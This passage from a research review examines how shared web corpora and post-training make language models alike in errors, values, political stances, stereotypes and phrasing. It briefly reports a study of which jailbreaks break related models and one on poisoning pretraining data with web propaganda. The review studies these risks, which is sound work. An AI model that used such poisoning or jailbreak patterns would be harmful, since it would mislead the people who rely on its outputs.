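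*DataDecide* doesn't report this for its ten tests, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) later measured something close to it for safety failures. The pattern of prompts on which models failed had a correlation of 0.98 between models with the same base, 0.81 between separate runs on the same corpus, and 0.78 between models trained on different corpora. Δ therefore averages only 0.03, although models trained on the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline, as ranked by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, had a correlation of only 0.65 with the rest.

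The 25 corpora behind this small difference consist mostly of text from Common Crawl, and many are variants or blends of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, so even the "different" pairs share a source and often part of a recipe. The result suggests that the choice among ordinary web corpora matters little for this behaviour and that a very strict filter can matter more. It can't show how much web text itself affects the models, because every corpus in the set includes it.

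### Fingerprints after instruction tuning

Mansour and Heckel tested the instruction-tuned versions of Falcon-7B and DCLM-7B to see whether fingerprints survive post-training. Their classifier, choosing only between RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, correctly identified the source of 99.0% of original documents, 97.4% of texts from the base models and 89.1% of texts from the tuned versions. Tuning therefore weakened the fingerprint but left most of it. However, the models again generated text from a single token, and few users prompt an assistant that way. A tuned model may fall back on web-like text when given so little, and its answers to ordinary questions could show a weaker fingerprint.

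Measurements inside the models also suggest that post-training changes relatively little. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much weight different models give each token when processing a document. Agreement averaged 0.97 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, 0.82 between two Pythia models of the same size that differed only in seed, and 0.76 between models with different developers, corpora and tokenizers. The Pythia pairs processed somewhat longer texts, so their figure isn't strictly comparable with the others.

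Two models can process text in much the same way and still give different answers, so their behaviour needs a separate test. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared Ai2's OLMo-7B, pretrained on Dolma, with Google's T5-11B, pretrained on C4. They finetuned each model separately on OLMo's usual instruction collection and on T5's, with three seeds for every combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as rating a treatment more highly when its description gives a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate.

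Models with the same base model had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The comparison used a silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, so biases still varied a lot among models with the same base.

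The original tuned models had scored in opposite directions on two biases, a preference for certain outcomes over risky ones and a tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Neither base model showed much of either bias. After tuning, most of the OLMo models scored below zero and most of the T5 models above zero, whichever instructions they were trained on. Something in each base model apparently determined the direction of the bias after tuning.

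That something may not be the corpus, because T5 and OLMo have quite different designs as well as training data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, whose designs are much closer, but Meta and Mistral haven't released the pretraining data for either model.

### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

In post-training, developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the assistant can learn to produce answers that score highly. To make one, developers usually train an existing language model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

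The team gave each reward model 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the scores of possible answers. They used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words for agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and for communion, such as "love" and "family". The models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than the models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the team asked for the worst thing.

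Both groups of models leaned towards communion, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the language models underneath, including versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B that had only gone through pretraining. To find which words best distinguish two models, they gave each token the score

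$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where *p* is its probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. The first factor stops tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating the list. In the instruction-tuned versions of these two models, "Freedom" came first out of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" came last except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

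The mathematics of post-training gives a reason for such differences to last. In the standard form of training with rewards, the ideal assistant gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where *r* is the reward and *β* is how strongly training follows it. Suppose that two developers train different base models with the same reward model and the same *β*. For any two answers, the reward multiplies the odds by the same factor in both models. If the first model's odds of answering "freedom" instead of "love" were ten times the second's before training, they will still be ten times as high afterwards. Users may not notice, because a strong reward for "love" would make both models give that answer nearly every time. But if each developer builds the reward model from the same base as the assistant, the reward itself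 can carry the original leaning and widen the gap.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see whether more preference data would remove the leaning. In a run with about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Larger datasets narrowed it further, but the two models came close together only with about 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that size. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

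These experiments rule out the preference data as the cause, since it was identical. The difference also appears in the pretrained versions, so instruction tuning is an unlikely origin. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of the corpus. Neither Meta nor Google has published its pretraining data, and their models also differ in tokenizer, design and training schedule. Both companies also trained these small models partly to imitate larger ones.

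Training largely on the public web doesn't guarantee the same leanings, since Llama and Gemma were both trained that way and differ. If the corpus is the cause, the difference must come from which pages each company selected or how much weight it gave them.

### Favourite metaphors before and after tuning

Assistants tend to give similar answers when asked the same open-ended question repeatedly, and many researchers blame post-training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for when this similarity starts. They sampled 50 responses from several Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models to each of 100 prompts, taken from the dataset behind the "Artificial Hivemind" dispute over whether different models give the same answers. The responses were already very similar after instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

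Instruction tuning might create this sameness or only expose it. To find out, the team tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [thing]". None of the 30 concerned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When the team then generated 100 metaphors on each topic, one image was clearly the most common for four of the five. Time, for example, was usually a river. The tuning data taught the format, but the tendency to use these images must have come from the base model.

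Next, the team added one metaphor per topic to the tuning data and repeated the test. The effect depended on how common the image already was:

- The model's existing favourite rose to between 48% and 92% of answers.
- The sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12%.
- Food images, such as time as a sandwich, didn't catch on at all, and time remained a river in 48% of answers.

Instruction tuning can evidently introduce new habits, but it takes more repetition than strengthening old ones. Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one, yet when they repeated the implausible metaphor for time in the tuning data, it took hold after five to seven copies. Commercial instruction collections can contain millions of examples, so a phrase could easily occur seven times, particularly if a chatbot wrote many of the answers.

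The team also tested three base models without tuning. They began the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help" to imitate an assistant and recorded each model's most frequent image.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
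| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |

Three developers' models use the same images for doubt and language, similar ones for hope, and different ones for nostalgia. The shared images are stock phrases in English, so a shared source would be enough to explain them, even if the developers used different files. The differences could come from different corpora or from any other difference between the models.

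A preliminary analysis by Fortier and colleagues found that an image's frequency in a model's corpus doesn't by itself predict whether it will be the model's favourite. They didn't study the corpora in any detail, but Olmo 3's is public, so researchers could study that one.

The favourites also depend on the prompt. A plainer prompt without the friendly opening produced much more varied images, and a prompt with three examples from nature shifted the answers towards mist, seeds and fog. So a corpus might also make models alike through the chatbot text it contains. Recent web crawls include a lot of this text, and DCLM's classifier gives higher scores to pages that resemble GPT-4's answers. A base model prompted with "Sure! Happy to help" may be imitating the clichés of earlier assistants. If so, part of the sameness that seems to come from pretraining began in another model's post-training.

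### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can also copy an assistant's habits by training a new model on its answers. This method, called distillation, can make models alike even if their pretraining corpora have nothing in common. Mansour and Heckel trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o. Before this training, a strong classifier could tell the two models' writing apart 97.4% of the time. Afterwards, accuracy was 79.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

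They suspect that something similar happened with DeepSeek-V3. They compared seven assistants' answers to prompts from OpenHermes, the instruction collection used to train DCLM's classifier. Their small classifier could tell most pairs of assistants apart reasonably well, but it did no better than chance at telling DeepSeek-V3 from GPT-4o. A stronger classifier still got 30% wrong. Both classifiers separated the pair much more easily on prompts from two other collections. This would be expected if DeepSeek had trained on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts, whereas general exposure to ChatGPT's writing on the web should have made the two models about equally alike on all three collections. This is an inference from the models' outputs, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

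Distillation makes it harder to tell why two finished assistants phrase an answer the same way. They may have learned from the same web pages, the same older assistant, or both. The classifiers here measure style and wording, so they do not show whether a distilled model takes on its teacher's opinions.

### The missing comparison

The experiments differ in what they vary and what they measure.

| Experiment | What differed between models | What stayed the same | What the team measured |
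|---|---|---|---|
| Mansour and Heckel, perplexity test | corpus | design, size, amount of text | prediction of web text |
| Magnusson and colleagues | corpus, size, seed | training setup | scores on ten tests |
| Itzhak and colleagues | base model, instruction data | tuning method | cognitive biases |
| Christian and colleagues, own reward models | base model, amount of preference data | preference data in each comparison, settings | ranking of value words |
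| Fortier and colleagues, tuning test | metaphors in the tuning data | base model | choice of metaphor |

The first two teams isolated the effect of the corpus but didn't measure values. The two that came closest to measuring values or judgement changed the whole base model, so the corpus is only one of several possible causes of any differences they found. None of the five teams tested values or opinions in models that differed only in their pretraining corpus and had the same post-training.

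Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model design on several corpora and tuning every version on the same instructions, but decided it was too expensive. DataDecide has now covered most of that expense for small models. Its pretraining took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors, or roughly $1.6 million at two dollars an hour, and its models are free to download. A researcher could tune them identically and compare their answers to questions about values. The main difficulty is that a model with one billion parameters may answer too inconsistently to show a difference between corpora.

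Even that experiment would mostly compare one selection of web pages with another. Adding a model with the same design and post-training, but pretrained on the Common Pile, would also test the influence of the web. If its values still matched the others', the shared web text could hardly be the main reason for the match.

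## Political attitudes and errors traced from documents to models

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can only study existing models. They can look for an opinion, a stereotype or an error in a public corpus, then test whether a model trained on that corpus shows it too. Ceron and colleagues did this for political opinions, using Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, which have almost no training datasets in common.

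### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

The team randomly sampled about 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and about 200,000 each from Dolmino 3, RefinedWeb and The Pile. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text. They also analysed the instruction examples and preference pairs from Olmo 3's post-training data.

Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The criteria in the prompt were partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), political positions, and which sides of an issue the document covered. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the document counted as political. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used.

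| Text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | late pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction data | post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
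| Preference data | post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six collections, although about 95% of the pretraining documents are neutral. The imbalance varies with the data recipe. The team's counts for the older Olmo 2 show about 2.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its main pretraining mix, so Ai2's changes between versions may have reduced the imbalance considerably.

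The labels contain many errors. In a test on 2,923 American news articles labelled by human annotators, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If they also miss more left-leaning documents in the corpora, the true imbalance is larger than the table shows.

However, the models also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. The error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, because only about 5% of the corpus documents received a political label. But neutral pages are so common that mislabelling 1% of them would account for more than a sixth of the supposedly political documents. The models did better on the team's second test, which used 145 documents from Dolma, but none of those documents was neutral.

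As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86% of these documents in RefinedWeb, 85% in Dolma 3 and 80% in Dolmino 3. These shares are weaker support than they seem, because 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the left-leaning share would have been 79%. The check suggests that the corpora lean left partly because the most-visited American news sites do.

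### Eight policies in separate corpora

A left-leaning document may be about abortion or about farming subsidies, so the team also measured the corpora's stance on eight specific policies. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini decide whether each document supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus's stance is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

The stance is 1 if every document that takes a side supports the policy, and −1 if they all oppose it. The table shows the stances calculated from the team's counts for two corpora. It also shows how well two human annotators agreed on a test set of 200 documents, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

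| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile | Annotators' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Open foreign policy (trade, alliances) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| Law and order (policing, surveillance) | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.66 |
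| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | −0.41 | −0.47 | 0.48 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | −0.49 | −0.47 | 0.70 |

GPT-5.4 mini averaged 84% recall and 78% precision on the same 200 documents, so roughly a fifth of its labels were wrong. The figures for single policies are less certain because only 26 to 68 of the documents took a side on each.

RefinedWeb and The Pile have nearly identical stances, with a correlation of 0.997. Each correlates at about 0.95 with Dolma 3. The average over all six pairs of pretraining corpora is 0.96, and leaving out the pair of Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, which both come from Ai2, barely changes it.

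The choice of policies makes high correlations likely. Four are left-wing and four are right-wing, so any two left-leaning corpora will tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the other four. Reversing the signs for the right-wing policies, so that a higher score always means further left, removes this effect, but the correlation between RefinedWeb and The Pile is still 0.98. The two corpora therefore share a general political direction and are also one-sided or divided on the same issues.

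On foreign policy and free markets, the stances in Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 have the same direction as those in the other two corpora but differ significantly in strength. Either Ai2's heavier filtering or its use of newer crawls could explain this.

### The source of the common lean

The corpora's shared source is a better explanation for why models lean the same way than developers' use of the same files. If models leaned the same way mainly because of the files, corpora built separately should lean in different ways, but these don't. A developer who replaced RefinedWeb with Dolma 3 would get a somewhat different mix of political text, but it would favour the same side on all eight policies.

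The source may be broader than Common Crawl, which makes up only 18% of The Pile by weight. But The Pile's political documents could still come mostly from ordinary web pages, because its many scientific papers and code files rarely take a side on migration. Measuring the stance of each of its 22 collections separately would settle this.

The method could also make the corpora look more alike than they are. GPT-5.4 mini labelled all of them, so if it tends to label ambiguous text as favouring the welfare state, every corpus's score will be too high. The human-labelled test documents all came from Dolma, so they can't show whether the errors are the same in the other corpora.

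Running the same classifier on the Common Pile would help separate these explanations. If it found the same stances in that dataset's government documents and old books, the cause would have to be something broader than the modern web, or a bias in the classifier.

### Why a match between a model and its corpus proves little

To measure the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. They worded each statement in six ways, combined each wording with 12 prompts and sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. A model scores close to 1 or −1 only if it consistently agrees or disagrees across wordings and prompts.

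The models' answers mostly leaned the same way as the corpora, but those of the base models often showed no clear leaning. Pythia's stance was statistically indistinguishable from zero on four of the eight policies, and its answers slightly favoured restricting migration, unlike its corpus. Many of its answers were also invalid.

| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
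| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |
| Olmo 3 after instruction tuning | instruction data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The team reports an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairs, five of which come from stages of Olmo 3, including its final version. The intervals are wide because each correlation is calculated from only eight points, and Pythia's interval includes zero.

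The mixture of left-wing and right-wing policies matters more here than in the comparison between corpora. A model that leaned left by the same amount on every policy, whatever its corpus contained, would have stances that correlate at 0.91 with RefinedWeb's, which is higher than Falcon2's actual 0.88. So most of these correlations could arise because the model and the corpus both lean left. There is some sign of a closer match, since both the models and the corpora generally have their weakest stance on law and order.

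Even a real match on each issue wouldn't show that a model got its opinions from its own corpus, because the corpora are so similar. For a model *M*, its own corpus *A* and another corpus *B*, the correlations must satisfy

$$r_{MB} \ge r_{MA}\,r_{AB} - \sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

Falcon2's correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.88, and RefinedWeb's correlation with The Pile is 0.997, so Falcon2's correlation with The Pile must be at least 0.84. Falcon2 was trained on RefinedWeb and not on The Pile, yet by this measure it matches The Pile almost as well as it matches RefinedWeb, and better than Pythia matches The Pile.

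Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations are not evidence of cause. A more informative comparison would focus on the policies where the corpora differ, such as free markets, and test whether the models differ in the same way. Three models are too few to make that test convincing, especially when one often fails to answer.

Post-training could also contribute to the common lean. Olmo 3's instruction data has a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies. Some of the political text in the post-training data seems to be answers about harmful stereotypes and respect for others, which the classifier may count as left-leaning. But the base version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as the tuned versions, and in the experiments on reward models and cognitive biases, leanings also lasted through later training.

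### Gender stereotypes from Dolma to OLMo

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied gender bias across 220 occupations in the first version of Dolma and in OLMo 7B, the model Ai2 trained on it. For each occupation, they retrieved up to 100,000 documents and counted gendered words such as "she" and "father" in sentences that mentioned the job. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 85%.

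The team then had the base model complete sentences such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and gave similar tasks to two tuned versions. The team collected more than three million generated texts and kept those with words for only one gender. The table shows, in percentage points, how far women's share of the models' texts was above or below their share in Dolma.

| Sector | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
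|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| All occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The base model reproduced Dolma's pattern and slightly exaggerated it. Part of the exaggeration may come from the counting method, which discards texts that mix male and female words. If a third of gendered words are female and each text contains two gendered words, chosen independently, only a fifth of the remaining texts will be about women. The real effect should be smaller, because gendered words in the same text usually refer to the same person.

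Preference training reversed the model's general shortage of women, so that it wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. But women's share rose by about 52 percentage points in the sciences and only 10 in construction, so correcting the overall imbalance left part of the stereotype of construction as men's work.

The post-training data is the likely reason. The instruction examples were 39% female, which is more balanced than Dolma, and the preferred answers in the preference data were more balanced than the rejected ones. But the researchers also changed the prompts, asking the tuned models to describe a specific person instead of finishing a sentence, which might itself have affected the choice of gender.

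The base model's stereotypes correlated strongly with Dolma's across many prompts and settings. But the study has the same weakness as the political one, because other web corpora probably contain similar stereotypes. Thaler and colleagues didn't test whether OLMo resembles Dolma more than it resembles another corpus, such as The Pile.

### A scanning error that became a scientific term

An error is much easier to trace when it has only one plausible origin. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) attribute the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a technique that doesn't exist, to two unrelated accidents. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017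 and 2019. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

Investigators of scientific fraud had noticed the phrase earlier. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist pointed it out in November 2022 in a paper that Springer Nature later retracted. Another investigator, Alexander Magazinov, suggested that it came from the column error in a 1959 article. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

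To test whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced it. For one passage, the 17 most likely completions from a later version, GPT-3.5, all contained the phrase. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which come from different companies, also produced it, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not.

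The team compared what is known about these models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely entered them through Common Crawl. This is consistent with OpenAI's use of filtered Common Crawl text for GPT-3 but not for GPT-2. But GPT-3 was also far larger, and larger models memorize more rare phrases. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the explanation by searching GPT-3's training files for the phrase.

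The test prompts also contained a strong hint. A model that continues a passage from a badly scanned paper may have memorized the scan, and might never mention vegetative electron microscopy when a student asks about microscopes. The newer models could have learned the phrase from the Iranian papers or from discussions of the scandal. The case is therefore evidence that the models share some kind of source, but it doesn't establish that they were trained on the same file.

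### State media in a Chinese web corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) strengthened their evidence in *State media control influences large language models* by combining a search of an open corpus with a training experiment. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus made from earlier selections of Common Crawl. They compared its documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles.

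More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political terms, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the term. It was highest for documents that mentioned meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. People and companies had copied the rest elsewhere. Blocking all the known government and news sites would therefore leave 88% of the matching documents in the corpus.

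The team then tested commercial models for traces of this text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave each model the first ten words. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. That rate was at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that both companies trained on such text, although it doesn't show whether either used CulturaX.

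To test how pretraining data affects the opinions a model expresses, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on other news from state-controlled media, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. They gave all versions the same instruction tuning in English, then asked them about Chinese politics.

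After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both answered that it is, whereas the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

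This experiment shows that the text can change a model's answers, which none of the correlations could show. The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, because Llama 2 was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text has more influence, and it had little other Chinese text to balance them. Results with Llama 3.1 were similar.

Commercial models show the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions that weren't about China. The team also used an AI judge to extend the test to 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's own language tended to be more favourable to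 its government.

Censorship, national pride and differences in post-training could contribute to these patterns. Post-training or other choices by a developer can also outweigh the influence of shared web text. The team's AI judge rated answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the prompts.

This evidence does not show that the Chinese government meant to influence language models, but others could try to do so on purpose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that propaganda posted on public web pages can survive filtering and end up in pretraining corpora.

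### How much a traced item proves

When two finished models give the same answer, tracing can help to explain why by finding the text that each probably learned from. How much a particular item proves depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{model produces the item} \mid \text{it trained on the text})}{P(\text{model produces the item} \mid \text{it did not})}$$

The ratio is close to 1 for an opinion such as support for environmental protection, because a model could learn it from millions of other documents. It is very large for "vegetative electron microscopy", because hardly anything else would lead a model to produce that phrase. Rare errors are therefore better evidence of shared text than common opinions are, even though opinions matter more to most users.

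One striking case is weak evidence of how often models reproduce errors or phrases from their training documents. Investigators noticed the microscopy phrase because it was absurd and had spread, and nobody has a list of the scanning errors that models did not reproduce. The rate has been measured for phrases from Chinese state media, and models completed fewer than 10% of them. The team had chosen phrases that models were especially likely to remember, so the rate for ordinary sentences should be even lower.

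Fully open models would allow a fairer estimate. Researchers could randomly sample false statements that appear in Dolma 3 but not in The Pile, and others that appear in The Pile but not in Dolma 3, then test Olmo 3 and Pythia on both samples. If each model mostly repeated the errors from its own corpus, the training data would almost certainly be the cause. Researchers could also measure what fraction of a corpus's errors a model picks up.

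## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Tracing explains one error at a time. To measure how often models fail together, researchers give many finished models the same questions and count the wrong answers they share. If models make the same mistakes, using one to check another is of little use, and a person wrongly rejected by one company's system has little chance of a different decision from a competitor's.

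### Two firms and one ranking

Researchers speak of a monoculture when many decision-makers depend on the same system. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm without a comparable disaster, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

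In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. They choose in random order, and each hires the remaining applicant it ranks highest. A firm can have its own staff rank the applicants, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses later has to take the next applicant on the same list. If both use their own staff, the later firm gets a fresh judgement of everyone left, and may spot a strong applicant whom the other firm underrated.

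Let *π* and *σ* be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let *π*<sub>1</sub> and *π*<sub>2</sub> be the true values of the applicants that *π* puts in first and second place. A fresh ranking is better for the later firm when

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0$$

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that even when the two rankings disagree about who is best, the applicant at the top of a ranking is still better on average than the runner-up. They also assume that a firm does better when the rival that chose before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions they prove that, however good the firms' staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would adopt whatever its rival did, but that would leave both with worse hires than if they had relied on their own staff.

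The loss is small in the two examples with figures. It is about 4% in a case with three applicants, and in a case with three firms the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss can be much larger if hiring some applicants would leave a firm worse off. In some such cases, the best possible hires would bring an overall gain, but the shared algorithm leads to an overall loss. An algorithm that is far more accurate than the staff improves hiring even if everyone uses it. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard description of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

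Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied a market with many firms, in which applicants prefer some firms to others. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If the firms share one, an applicant who is good enough for one firm is good enough for all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. If each firm judges separately, some have to settle for a firm they like less. Applicants are therefore better off on average when firms share an algorithm.

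When firms share a hiring algorithm, they choose worse applicants than if they judged separately, because many separate judgements together identify the strongest applicants almost perfectly, as long as very large errors are rare. Sharing also hurts some strong applicants, because anyone the algorithm underrates has no second chance at another firm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no serious risk to overall welfare there.

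The gain to applicants depends on people competing for a fixed number of places. There is no similar gain when two people ask different chatbots whether two medicines are safe to take together and get the same wrong answer.

### Sharing parts instead of whole systems

Competing companies rarely run the same model, but their models may have a lot in common. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea of monoculture to systems that share components such as training data. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that such systems tend to fail the same people. To test it, they compare how often all *k* systems fail the same person with how often this would happen if the failures were unrelated:

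$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{system } i \text{ fails the person})}$$

If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, all three would wrongly refuse the same 0.1% of applicants. If the actual figure is 1%, *H*, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate, is 10.

The team trained small models on credit records and US census data to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same records with models that each learned from their own sample of the same dataset. Sharing records generally raised *H*, though not in every case, and hardly changed the models' error rates. The difference between the two conditions shrank as the samples grew.

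The convergence is relevant to pretraining corpora because they are so large. Models learn nearly the same things from two huge random samples of the web, even if the samples share no pages. Models that share only a data source and a recipe might therefore make the same mistakes almost as often as models trained on the same files. But the experiment used small models and tables of personal data, so its results are only suggestive for language models.

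Sharing a pretrained model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and some on top of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on a large collection of web images and captions. The classifiers trained from scratch had more failures in common than those built on CLIP. The team suspects that CLIP's broad training kept the classifiers built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, models that share a large corpus can have fewer failures in common than models that share only a small, narrow one.

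Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish shared failures that retraining can fix from those it can't. Some errors result from random choices during training, and a second run may avoid them. Others result from gaps in the data. If a group makes up a fraction *p* of the population, a random sample of *N* people contains nobody from that group with probability

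$$(1-p)^N$$

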